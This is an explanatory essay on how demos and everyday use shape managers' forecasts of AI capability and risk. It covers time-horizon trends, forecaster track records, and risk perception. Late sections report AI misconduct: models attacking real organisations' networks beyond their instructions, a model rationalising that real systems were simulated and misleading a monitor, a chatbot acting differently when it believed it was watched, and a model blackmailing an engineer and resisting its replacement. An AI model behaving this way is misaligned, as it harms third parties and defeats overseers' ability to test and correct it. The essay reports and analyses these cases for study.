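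Late costs don't explain the result of the original METR trial, however. After a colleague reviewed their work, the developers spent an average of 15 minutes on changes for tasks where they could use AI and 9 minutes where they couldn't, a difference that could be due to chance. The mix of tasks can't explain the result either, because the developers chose the tasks before the coin flip. They were wrong about the speed of their own work on a fixed set of tasks, which should have been about the easiest thing to judge. Managers have to estimate an agent's effect on other people's work while the tasks change and some costs are still to come. CFOs, who report larger gains from AI than their own estimates of revenue and staffing imply, may have the same difficulty.

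### When a company relies on its users' impressions

AI companies have used staff surveys to help judge whether a model is dangerous. Before releasing a model, Anthropic considers whether it could automate AI research, which might make AI progress much faster and harder to control. In early 2026, the company argued that this risk was very low for Claude Opus 4.6 because the model couldn't easily do the job of an entry-level Anthropic researcher. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out that this judgement rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. The company had other tests, but the model did so well on most of them that they no longer showed its limits.

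Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the model's abilities, risks and test results, includes another internal survey. According to *Section 2*, a set of online notes on the card, 18 people answered. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four thought there was a 50% chance it could after three months of work on the software around it. Staff thought it was still much worse than senior researchers at managing a week-long task by itself.

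One yes out of 18 is hard to interpret. The survey is useful for finding out whether the model could do the job, not what share of people thought it could. The one person who said yes might have been the only one who had given it a suitable task, or might have had an unusually low opinion of entry-level researchers. A larger sample would help only if people's mistakes tended to cancel out, and the developers in METR's trial mostly erred in the same direction.

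The productivity figures vary even more. Staff who used Opus 4.6 said it had raised their productivity by between 30% and 700%, with an average of 152%, according to a LessWrong comment that quotes the card. They all worked for the same company and used the same model. Some of the variation must come from their different jobs, but they probably also interpreted the question differently. METR suspects that many of Anthropic's respondents count time saved on tasks they would never have done without AI, as in the website example.

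Anthropic reported a fourfold gain in productivity from Mythos Preview. Redwood Research questions what that figure means in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. On one straightforward reading, AI benefits the company as much as if each member of its technical staff could do four hours' work in every hour without it. That would be a much larger gain than most people mean when they say a tool makes them four times as fast.

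The card is more cautious. Anthropic wrote there that its main reason for thinking the model couldn't yet replace researchers was its own extensive everyday use of the model, and that early claims of large gains from AI hadn't held up. Here regular use, or at least a closer look at claims from the first few weeks, did correct a first impression, but it took a company full of experts with a strong reason to check.

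If staff tend to overrate the model and still say it can't replace a researcher, their conclusion is more likely to be right. It would be more worrying if they underrated it, for example because they keep using it for the same tasks and haven't tried the ones it has recently become able to do.

Outside evidence can help settle the question. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 was still well below its human engineers at AI research and development, and METR's testing was consistent with that. A company deciding whether an agent can do a job could similarly have someone other than the agent's enthusiastic users check its work.

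### Beliefs about AI in general

Regular use may also change what people believe about AI as a whole, including things they can't check. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) asked 2,028 UK adults to talk to a chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the chatbot's internal workings to make it more or less "relationship-seeking" and randomly assigned people to different versions. The warmest version joked, described feelings and claimed to have had its own experiences, while the coldest was formal and impersonal.

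After a month, people who had talked to the warmer versions were more inclined to believe that AI systems in general are conscious and can feel pleasure and pain. They scored 4.9 points higher, on a scale of 0 to 100, than people who had talked to the colder ones. In a separate experiment, in which 1,506 people had only one conversation each, the difference was 0.9 points, which could easily be chance.

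This is only tentative evidence that general beliefs about AI need repeated exposure to change, because the researchers randomly assigned people to a warm or cold chatbot but not to a month of use or a single session. They also didn't survey the single-session group again until a month later, so one conversation may have had an effect that faded.

In the same study, regular use did correct one first impression. In the first session, people rated the warmer chatbots 11 points more engaging than the colder ones. By the twentieth, the advantage had shrunk to 4 points, because people got bored of the warmer chatbots and grew to like the colder ones. They could tell whether they were still enjoying the conversation without records or a control group, but they had no such way to find out whether AI is conscious. On that question, more exposure moved them in whichever direction the chatbot's manner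 suggested.

If the same is true at work, regular use should correct managers' views of whether an agent is pleasant or easy to use long before it corrects their views of what it saves. It might also change their beliefs about AI in general without making those beliefs more accurate. The month's conversations totalled only two or three hours, which many executives spend using AI in a fortnight. But the chatbot was designed to affect people's feelings about it, and nobody knows whether an agent that reconciles accounts would change general beliefs similarly.

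### Asking AI for the forecast

Many regular users also ask AI for advice, which could affect their forecasts more directly. In the Nvidia experiment by Parra-Moyano and colleagues, consulting ChatGPT made executives' forecasts worse and talking to peers made them better. Çelebi (2025) reports in *AI made executives worse at stock picking* that the ChatGPT users raised their one-month share-price forecasts by an average of $5.11, while those who talked to peers lowered theirs by about $2.20.

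The experiment tested forecasting with AI rather than forecasting about AI, and it is a weaker test than it first appears. Everyone forecast the same share's price over the same month, so there was only one outcome to judge the forecasts against, and a jump in the price would probably have favoured the more optimistic group. Participants also had only one session with ChatGPT, and the version they used had no access to current market data, which most AI products now have.

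The evidence on overconfidence doesn't depend on the share price, but it is indirect. The researchers counted how often people gave forecasts with decimals, such as $142.37 instead of $140, and treated this as a sign of overconfidence. ChatGPT users gave decimals more often after their session, and people who had talked to peers gave them less often. A more direct test would have been to ask people for a price range and check how often it contained the actual price.

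One suggested explanation for the peer groups' caution in the experiment is that people in a group hear different views and don't want to look naive. People who use AI regularly mostly do so alone, so a manager could use an agent every day for a year without hearing that a colleague gave up on it for the same task. But talking to peers might not help if they have all seen the same vendor's demo.

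## Does trying today's AI improve forecasts of what comes next?

Trying an AI agent gives a manager some idea of what it can do now. To forecast what agents will do next year, the manager also needs to know how fast they are improving, which a single session can't show.

Suppose an agent can handle tasks that take a human expert four hours. If that length doubles every $d$ months, then after $t$ months it will be

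$$L(t) = 4 \times 2^{t/d} \text{ hours}$$

If the length of task that agents can handle doubles every four months, it will grow from four hours to 32 in a year. If it doubles every seven months, it will reach only about 13 hours. Two managers could watch the same demo, agree about everything they saw, and still make forecasts that differ by more than a factor of two.

### How fast are agents improving?

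The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, measures the length of hacking tasks that AI agents complete 80% of the time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the institute estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every 8 months, then revised the estimate to 4.7 months in February 2026. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's results on software tasks. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the doubling time at about 3.5 months for 2025, based on tasks that agents complete half the time.

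| Estimate | Doubling time (months) | Length after a year, starting from 4 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Software tasks, 50% success, 2025 | 3.5 | 43 hours |
| Software tasks, 80% success, since late 2024 | 4.2 | 29 hours |
| Hacking tasks, 80% success, February 2026 estimate | 4.7 | 23 hours |
| Hacking tasks, 80% success, November 2025 estimate | 8 | 11 hours |

The February estimate doesn't depend much on any one model. Leaving out a single model gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months, or a projection of 21 to 30 hours after a year. But AISI then tested two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and both did much better than even the faster trend predicted. The institute couldn't tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a new trend.

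The starting level is uncertain too. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the choice of tasks alone often makes time horizon estimates uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours on all of METR's tasks, but only about 7 hours when METR left out the publicly available ones. The uncertainty is even larger for an early version of Mythos Preview, with a range of 8.5 to 55 hours in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, because only 5 of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer.

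For a forecast more than a few months ahead, an error in the rate of progress usually matters more than an error in the current level of capability. Suppose a manager estimates that agents can handle four-hour tasks today and that this length doubles every 4.2 months. Agents would then reach 40-hour tasks in 14 months. If they can already handle eight-hour tasks, it would take 10 months. If instead the four-hour estimate is right but the doubling time is 8 months, it would take 27. Even a perfect demo would correct only the four-month error, because it shows the current level and not the doubling time.

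Most demos can't measure even current capability well. METR found that GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR reports that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A manager could run one of these tasks ten times and still learn little about the others.

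Repeating the demo later would provide some evidence about the trend, but the estimate would be imprecise. Suppose capability doubles every 4.2 months and each demo measures its level to within a factor of two, with independent errors. Results from two demos six months apart would be consistent with anything from a doubling every two months to almost no progress. With demos a year apart, the plausible range for the doubling time would still be about 3 to 8 months. Using the same tasks both times would cancel out some of the error, but the manager would probably do better to look up the published trend.

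### Impressions that go out of date

The best reason for managers to try an agent now may be that they last tried one long ago. If the length of tasks agents can complete doubles every 4.2 months, someone whose impression is a year old will underestimate it by a factor of about seven.

AISI's tests of hacking ability show how quickly an impression of AI can become outdated. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. The model completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI said at the time that it couldn't be sure the model could attack a well-defended system.

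AISI later built harder tests, including a network called Zero Energy with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run, 23 in total. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time.

A real company's network could well be harder to attack than the test network, which had no active defenders. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Even so, a security director still relying on the April result would have had a badly outdated view of what AI could do.

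The institute's own staff also expected slower progress. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, quotes its chief executive, Henry de Zoete: "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." The institute tests new models regularly and had already reported that progress was speeding up. Its staff knew current capabilities well and still underestimated what came next, although part of their mistake may have been overestimating how hard the new test was.

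Trying today's AI can also correct a mistaken belief about what AI will never do. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) recalls writing a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. He thinks that was probably true at the time, but he had also suspected that language models might be the wrong tool. By August 2026, AI agents held five of the top ten places in a major forecasting competition, and de Neufville had changed his mind. He had been working with a company that makes one of these agents, so he had seen the technology up close but also had a reason to think well of it.

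### How much should one new model change a forecast?

People who follow AI closely can also read too much into the latest release. In August 2025, Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* lowered the estimated chance that AI would fully automate AI research before 2028, partly because progress that year hadn't been unusually fast. Early in 2026, the same blog raised its expectations after two rounds of new models did better than predicted. Both changes may have been reasonable given the evidence at the time, but a company that followed them would have rewritten its plan twice in under a year.

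A new result should change a forecast of the trend only if it differs from what the trend implied. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) found this pattern in a survey of experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records) about what would change their estimates of the probability of a threefold acceleration in AI progress. They said they would learn little if AI beat people at a set of day-long research tasks, because many already expected that by 2027. If AI beat human researchers at month-long projects, the experts' median estimate would rise to 20.5% and the superforecasters' to 18%.

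Managers who haven't tried AI for a while may mistake steady progress for acceleration. Suppose a manager last used an agent a year ago, when it could handle half-hour tasks, and now sees one handle a four-hour task. That eightfold improvement will probably feel like a sudden leap, even though a steady doubling every four months would produce the same result. The manager should raise their estimate of AI's current capability a lot, without concluding that progress has accelerated.

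### How well have close observers forecast AI?

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, brought together 169 experts and superforecasters to forecast AI, climate technology, nuclear weapons and other subjects. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares their forecasts with the outcomes of the first 38 questions to be settled. On AI, they had expected much slower progress:

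| What happened | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition maths problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions on many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

All four outcomes depended on language models improving, so they are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones. The same forecasters made the opposite mistake about climate technology, expecting more progress than occurred. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Both groups also expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they actually did.

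Across all the settled questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. They did far better than educated members of the public, but individually they were no more accurate than a simple rule that extended the existing trend. That rule had an advantage because many questions were about things that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but the median didn't clearly beat the rule either.

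Forecasts for 2025 were closer. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey in which people predicted benchmark scores about a year ahead. The median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of extremely difficult maths problems, was 40%, and the best score was 40.7%. Forecasts were too low on two other benchmarks. The median was 60% on a test of simple computer use, where the result was 72.6%, and the forecast for a hacking benchmark was 20 percentage points too low. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the same forecasters underestimated AI companies' revenue and overestimated how much the public would care about AI.

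The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a regular survey of experts, superforecasters and the public. In the first results, reported in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), experts generally expected slower progress than the leaders of AI companies did. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a later round, held between 20 April and 11 May 2026. Participants forecast how long a software task any model would, by the end of 2026, complete 80% of the time. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median forecasts were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public.

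On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Mythos Preview. The year-end forecasts now look too low unless progress nearly stopped in May, and AISI's results suggest it didn't.

The experts may have gone wrong by in effect forecasting a slowdown, though they may have had good reasons to expect one. Their forecast that the length would rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of December implies a doubling about every seven months. At the recent rate of one doubling every 4.2 months, it would reach 6 hours. The technical workers in METR's survey also in effect forecast a slowdown, in their own productivity gains.

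Even people who expect fast progress can set their forecasts too low. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* predicted that the best model at the end of 2026 would have a time horizon of about 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours. By February, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours. In May, METR estimated at least 16 hours for Mythos Preview, which is already above the low end of the forecast. METR's measurements won't be reliable enough to show whether 24 hours was a good guess unless it adds longer tasks.

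None of this shows whether using AI makes people better at forecasting it. The institute's published results compare people by expertise, and a search in December 2026 found no breakdown by how much they used AI. In 2022 the experts put more than twice as much probability as the superforecasters on what actually happened in AI. That might be because they worked close to the technology or because they knew more about the research. By 2026, however, the superforecasters expected faster progress than the experts on at least one question. The median superforecaster expected models to complete eight-hour tasks with 80% success by 2028, compared with 2030 for the median expert and 2037 for the public.

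### Why the same demo can help one forecast and hurt another

An accurate capability forecast can lead to a worse impact forecast if the manager had previously made two mistakes that cancelled out. Suppose that in two years agents will be able to do 80% of a purchasing team's work. The company will let them do only 40% of that, because of contracts, data access and old software, and checking will use up half of the time they save. The overall saving will be

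$$0.8 \times 0.4 \times 0.5 = 16\%$$

A sceptical manager who thinks agents will be able to do only 20% of the work, and forgets the other two factors, will forecast a 20% saving. That forecast is off by only 4 percentage points because the two mistakes nearly cancel out. If a demo then correctly convinces the manager that agents will be able to do 80% of the work, but they still forget the other factors, they will forecast an 80% saving and be off by 64 points.

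The same demo could even help an executive who, like most in the four-country survey, expects AI to have no effect on productivity over the next three years. In this example, raising the forecast from zero to 10% would improve it.

METR gives several reasons why a long time horizon doesn't translate directly into automated jobs. Its figures describe what a newcomer could do in a given time, whereas an experienced employee already knows the customers, the systems and past problems. METR's tasks are also mostly technical and have clear measures of success, while most jobs involve other people and results that a computer can't score. Agents did substantially worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic scoring. Prepared demo tasks usually have the same advantages as METR's tasks, since they are self-contained, come with clear instructions and have an obvious end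 point.

Past forecasts give only partial support to the idea that people overestimate impact. An earlier analysis of predictions on the forecasting site Metaculus, published by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, found that people had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated other measures, including, to a lesser extent, economic ones. The 2025 survey found nearly the reverse for revenue. One participant, writing for the AI blog Planned Obsolescence, had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue.

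The two findings may not conflict, because AI companies' revenue measures what customers spend, not what they gain. Many of those customers may have been impressed by a demo themselves.

### Has enthusiasm been closer to the truth?

Someone who left a demo in 2022 convinced that AI would soon do far more than experts expected would have been right about maths, exam questions and long texts. Progress in language models surprised most experts in both 2022 and 2023, according to Planned Obsolescence. A manager could reasonably decide to trust a demo that makes them more optimistic about what AI will be able to do.

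That is decent advice for someone who expects little or no progress. But it is much easier to predict that AI will improve than to predict how much and by when. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had graded five bold public predictions by September, and only the prediction of a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad had come true. The failures included predictions that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and that radiologists would be obsolete. The site picks the most attention-grabbing predictions, so its 20% success rate is not a reliable measure of forecasts in general. Still, the results show that people can be right about the direction of AI progress and give dates too inaccurate to use in a hiring plan.

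A larger record shows why direction isn't the same as calibration. The State of AI Report, an investor-run annual review, made 69 predictions between 2018 and 2025 and graded 33 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong. It counts them simply as hits or misses, without probabilities, so they have no Brier score. But we can calculate how two imaginary readers would have done if an enthusiast had given every prediction a 90% chance and a sceptic had given every prediction 20%:

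| Brier score (lower is better) | Enthusiast (90%) | Sceptic (20%) | Always 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partly correct predictions count as wrong | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Partly correct predictions left out | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.25 |

Whether the enthusiast or the sceptic did better depends on how we treat 13 ambiguous cases. However we treat them, both did worse than someone who knew nothing about AI and answered 50% every time. To do better, a manager has to tell likely predictions from unlikely ones, and a demo that makes every prediction about AI seem more likely won't help.

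## Do demos make the risks of AI easier or harder to see?

Most demos show an AI doing something useful, but some show it doing something dangerous. An ordinary demo probably makes serious risks harder to see, because a session without an accident feels like good evidence of safety but is usually very weak evidence. A demo of dangerous behavior can prove within a minute that a particular harm is possible, but the audience still has to guess how likely it is.

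No known study has measured how demos affect managers' estimates of AI risk. The nearest evidence comes from studies of other hazards and of passengers in automated vehicles, opinion surveys, and accounts by people who gave demos to lawmakers.

### Why an uneventful session feels safe

In the 2006 paper *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk*, the psychologist Elke Weber tried to explain why climate change frightened so few people. Weber argued that people worry when something feels dangerous, and that this feeling comes much more from experience than from statistics. Few people had suffered anything they would blame on climate change, and years of ordinary weather made scientists' warnings less alarming. Weber also expected people who rely on experience to worry too little about a rare event most of the time, and too much just after it happens.

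A short demo can make a risk look smaller or larger than it is. If an agent makes a serious mistake on one task in fifty, most managers who watch it do five tasks will see no serious mistakes. Nearly all the others will see one, which is a rate of 20%, ten times the true rate.

A demo may also change how a risk feels for reasons unrelated to how often the agent fails. Paul Slovic's *Perception of Risk* (1987) reviewed surveys in which people rated dozens of hazards, and two qualities explained much of the pattern in their ratings. One was dread, which was high for hazards that seemed uncontrollable and potentially catastrophic. The other was how new and poorly understood a hazard seemed. Dread better predicted how risky people thought a hazard was and how strictly they wanted it regulated.

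A hands-on demo could plausibly make an AI agent seem more controllable and more familiar. The manager can stop the agent at any moment, and after half an hour it no longer seems strange. But the same agent might later run overnight, unsupervised and with access to the customer database, and the sense of control the manager gained from the demo would then be mostly unjustified.

### What passengers learn from one ride

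Riding in an automated vehicle is something like a hands-on demo of a technology that rarely fails but can kill people. In *Autonomous Shuttle Operating on Highways and Gravel Roads in Rural America* (Mason, Carney and Gaspar, 2022), 85 people over 65 took a 90-minute trip around eastern Iowa, on highways, gravel roads and small-town streets. Afterwards, they trusted automated vehicles more, thought them more reliable and were less suspicious of them.

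A safety driver sat at the controls and sometimes took over. The shuttle drove itself for 58% of the route in the project's first phase and 93% in the third, but the researchers found no sign that the ride changed beliefs more in one phase than in another. The groups were small, so the researchers could easily have missed a difference. Still, passengers seem to have gained trust even when a human did a lot of the driving. They underestimated how much of the trip the automation had handled, so they weren't simply giving it credit for the driver's work.

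Other studies had similar findings. In *Effects of an Unexpected and Expected Event on Older Adults’ Autonomic Arousal*, older people's average trust rose from 7.1 to 9.2 out of 10 over a series of autonomous journeys, and it was also 9.2 straight after an unexpected stop. In *A cross-country comparison of user experience of public autonomous transport*, 957 passengers surveyed in a Swiss town felt very safe on the whole, even though some mentioned sudden braking and other critical situations. The passengers may have been right to feel safe, because a vehicle that brakes hard may be avoiding a crash, but a passenger can't easily tell a sensible stop from a near miss.

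*Effects of deceleration profiles and driving speed on usability and user perception* reports an experiment in which people rated an autonomous wheelchair as safer and more reliable after using it, but their ratings of its convenience and speed didn't clearly change. We might expect the reverse, because people can learn more from a short ride about whether a wheelchair is convenient than about how often it would fail over a year. Some of this could be chance, but it fits the idea that people treat an uneventful ride as evidence of reliability.

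Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock calculated how much driving it would take to show that automated cars are safe in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the RAND Corporation. American drivers were causing about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, the shortcut for judging a run without failures, a fleet of automated cars would have to drive

$$\frac{3}{1.09 / 100{,}000{,}000} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

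without a death before anyone could say with 95% confidence that it was at least as safe. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years. Less serious accidents happen more often, so they need less driving: about 3.9 million miles without an injury, or 1.6 million without any reported crash.

If each trip in Iowa covered 50 miles, it would take 5.5 million trips to cover 275 million miles. An automated shuttle ten times as deadly as a human driver would still almost certainly have carried all 85 passengers without incident.

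The passengers may have been right to trust the shuttle more. Automated vehicles may well be safer than human drivers, and anyone who expected a crash within the hour had good reason to reconsider. Mason and colleagues want older people to try the technology so that they accept it, and also hope that people's trust will match what it can do. A ride seems much better suited to increasing acceptance. The passengers had volunteered, and the researchers suspect that reluctant people stayed away, so a nervous manager whose company makes them attend a demo might react differently.

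### Do people who use AI worry less about it?

If using AI has a similar effect, users should see fewer dangers in it than non-users, and in most surveys they do. In a survey published by Google, which sells AI, 14% of people who used AI a lot were concerned about its risks rather than excited about its possibilities, compared with 31% of users in general and 71% of non-users. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports similar results from a 37-country survey by Gallup and Microsoft, in which frequent users generally trusted AI more and worried about it less.

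Worry can also stop people from using AI. Suppose half of all people are concerned about AI and using it changes nobody's mind. If 33% of the concerned people and 72% of the others use AI, then 31% of users and 71% of non-users will be concerned, which are the same figures Google's survey found. Pablo Diego-Rosell, a senior scientist at Gallup, told Gault that "we do not know which direction that relationship runs".

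At least some of the difference comes from worried people staying away. In *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) asked those who didn't use chatbots why not. Six in ten gave lack of interest as a major reason. The next most common major reasons were worries about privacy and accuracy.

Younger Americans use chatbots more than older ones but are also more pessimistic about AI, the opposite of what we'd expect if use reliably made people less worried. Gottfried and colleagues found that 48% of adults under 30 expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, compared with 37% of those aged 50 or over. In another US survey by Bentley University and Gallup, the share of adults under 30 who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 27% in 2024 to 47% in 2026, while familiarity with AI increased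 in every age group. So a population can use AI more and fear it more at the same time. But young people have particular reasons to worry, such as finding a first job, and those who use AI most may still be less worried than their friends.

The best evidence that use itself lowers perceived risk is the experiment by Haslberger and colleagues. People randomly assigned to use ChatGPT for three short tasks were 7 to 10 percentage points less likely to call AI a serious threat to humanity. Google's survey found a much larger gap, 40 points, between users and non-users. The two studies asked different questions, and one session is much less exposure than years of use, but the comparison suggests that selection could explain much of the survey gap.

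Improving an email probably taught those participants little about threats to humanity. Someone who watched the 2023 chatbot make mistakes might reasonably have found that chatbot less threatening, but the question was about AI in general.

People sometimes judge AI's effect on society separately from their own experience with it. In *Human Purpose in Peril*, Rainie and Anderson (2026) found that 42% of US AI users thought AI had improved their own critical thinking, and only 8% thought it had made it worse. Yet 55% of all US adults weren't confident that people would keep their ability to think critically, and only 15% were. Since about two thirds of adults had used AI in the past week, many people probably hold both views. They may be flattering themselves, but they may also have noticed that a good experience with a chatbot doesn't show what happens when everybody uses one. A manager could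 apply the same caution to a good experience with an agent.

### A danger that appears only in the right conditions

Some failures are rare because the conditions that cause them are rare. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had instructions to attack a practice target, but the tests were set up wrongly and gave them access to the real internet. In most cases the models wrote, and may have believed, that they were in a simulation.

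Anthropic had to search many transcripts (records of what a model wrote and did) to find these cases. It first examined about 141,000 and found three incidents. A fourth was in transcripts that this search had missed. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, including many from other kinds of work, and found no other incidents as serious.

The four incidents involved seven test runs, or about one for every 69 million transcripts scanned. But this rate is almost useless as an estimate of risk, because most of those transcripts gave the model no chance to do anything similar. When Anthropic recreated the most serious incident in a simulation, the model involved, Claude Mythos 5, took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

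Additional ordinary demos therefore wouldn't help. A manager could watch an agent file expenses 10,000 times without a problem and still not know what it would do in a situation like this one. The rule of three applies only if future tasks resemble the ones in the demos.

Anthropic thinks the behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, when nobody has asked the model to attack anything, and its released products have safeguards that the test models lacked. A manager who concludes from a demo that an agent is safe for drafting letters may well be right. However, Anthropic's pre-release checks are far more thorough than any demo, and even they hadn't revealed that its models could behave this badly.

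One of the models, Claude Opus 4.7, identified its target as a real company but attacked it anyway, treating anything it could reach as part of the exercise. An office agent that edits every folder it can open, whether or not it should, would make a milder version of the same mistake, which a demo that uses one prepared folder can't reveal.

Watching closely might not have been enough either. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated, and Anthropic at first mostly accepted this. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published in July, treated the incidents mainly as operational failures. By September the company had concluded that the model's reasoning was biased, because it kept dismissing strong evidence that the systems were real. The same reasoning misled one of the automated monitors Anthropic tested on the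 transcript. A manager ten minutes into a demo is in a much weaker position to question an agent's confident explanation of what it is doing.

### Demos designed to show danger

One demo is enough to show that a danger is possible, though no demo can rule it out. Several groups have used such demos to persuade policymakers to take AI's risks more seriously.

Pluribus News' *AI safety nonprofit demos dangers for lawmakers* describes a 2025 session for legislative staff in Sacramento, California, by the Civic AI Security Program (CivAI), a nonprofit founded by two software engineers. The audience saw simulated scam emails, deepfakes and false news stories. Josh Lowenthal, a member of the state assembly, had let CivAI imitate him, and called the copies of his voice and image "strikingly accurate". Michael Moore, an information security official in Arizona, showed CivAI's demo to election officials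 in the state's 15 counties. "If I make a deepfake of you, that changes you," he said, and he found that more people understood the danger when they saw it applied to themselves.

Letting people hear a copy of their own voice seems close to the best use of a demo. They can judge it better than almost anything else an AI might produce, so they don't have to trust the presenter. It also shows them what AI can do now, and demos are best at correcting beliefs about that. One of CivAI's founders said he hoped lawmakers would act on the present state of the technology instead of "some outdated impression of it".

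Some dangers are harder for audiences to check. In February 2025 the Center for AI Policy, a group that campaigned for AI safety laws, held an exhibition in a congressional office building with research teams from 14 universities. According to the center's *CAIP Showcases Advanced AI Risks to Congress in First-of-its-Kind Tech Exhibition*, a member of Congress and many staffers tried tools that designed new viruses, faked audio and misrepresented where drones were. Staffers could hear whether the fake audio was convincing, but hardly any could tell whether a virus design would work, so they had to rely on what the presenters told them about that risk, as they would in a briefing.

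A team from MIT gave several groups of congressional staffers a five-minute demo at a Center for AI Policy event that month, probably the same exhibition. The staffers saw a hospital chatbot that normally told badly injured patients to seek emergency care. The presenters then instructed it to keep costs down. It followed the instruction when it believed its developers were evaluating it, and went back to recommending emergency care when it believed nobody was watching. The presenters compared the chatbot to a politician who hides their views until after the election. The reaction the presenters remembered best was "that's terrifying".

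The worrying part was that the people in charge couldn't learn from their tests what the chatbot would do in use. This lesson is subtle, because the chatbot's secret behaviour was arguably better for patients. A staffer who thought that AI had tried to deny care to the injured would have been alarmed by the wrong thing.

The team had also chosen this example over more dramatic ones because it worked reliably, and every showing went as planned. A demo of danger can therefore have a golden path, as a product launch can. Suppose researchers try 1,000 situations and show the audience one in which a model misbehaves. They are almost certain to find an example if the model misbehaves in one situation in ten, and they will still find one more than 99% of the time if it misbehaves in one in 200. The audience sees the same thing in both cases, although the model misbehaves 20 times as often in the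 first.

The best-known example of this problem is a test that Anthropic ran on Claude Opus 4 in 2025. Semafor's *Anthropic’s AI resorts to blackmail in simulations* (2025) reports that the model, working as an assistant at a fictional company, read emails showing that it would be replaced and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment-science team, who told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the point of the test was to have something to describe to policymakers, with results "visceral enough to land with people".

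Another researcher on the project had a more technical aim, to find out whether a model would ever do something so harmful without being told to misbehave. The two aims are compatible, and neither required such situations to be common. Anthropic wrote at the time that the scenarios were artificial and that it knew of no such case in real use.

How often the model resorted to blackmail depended heavily on the details of the test. One critic rewrote the scenario to make it more realistic and saw blackmail in only 1 of 30 runs, although the model still tried to undermine the decision to replace it in about half of them. The critic found this more alarming than the original result, but then discovered that changing one part of the instructions made the model behave very differently. Someone who had heard only that "the AI blackmailed an engineer" could not take any of this into account.

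### Would an informed optimist change their mind?

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who takes the risk of human extinction seriously, doubts that demos like these will persuade people who understand AI well and still expect it to turn out fine. Such a person can look at how the researchers set up the demo, decide that the AI's behavior was unsurprising, and see no reason to change their mind.

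This reasoning is sound in principle. If someone thinks a demo had a 95% chance of turning out as it did whether or not advanced AI is a serious threat, then seeing it shouldn't change their estimate of the threat. The 95% estimate is the weak point. Byrnes notes that almost anything an algorithm does can seem obvious afterwards, so the optimist may think they predicted the result when they didn't.

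Byrnes argues more broadly that people dismiss the risk for different reasons. Some, in his view, are wrong about how AI systems will behave, and a demo might correct them. Others expect companies or governments to stop anyone from running a dangerous system. A demo of an AI misbehaving doesn't address that belief, because the belief is about how people will act.

One reply is that the demos so far have been too weak. Someone who doubts that a small piece of metal could hurt them from across a field will believe it once a bullet knocks an apple out of their hand. Byrnes accepts that a strong enough demo would convince some people, but he thinks someone who trusts institutions to prevent a disaster could reasonably remain unconvinced until one happened.

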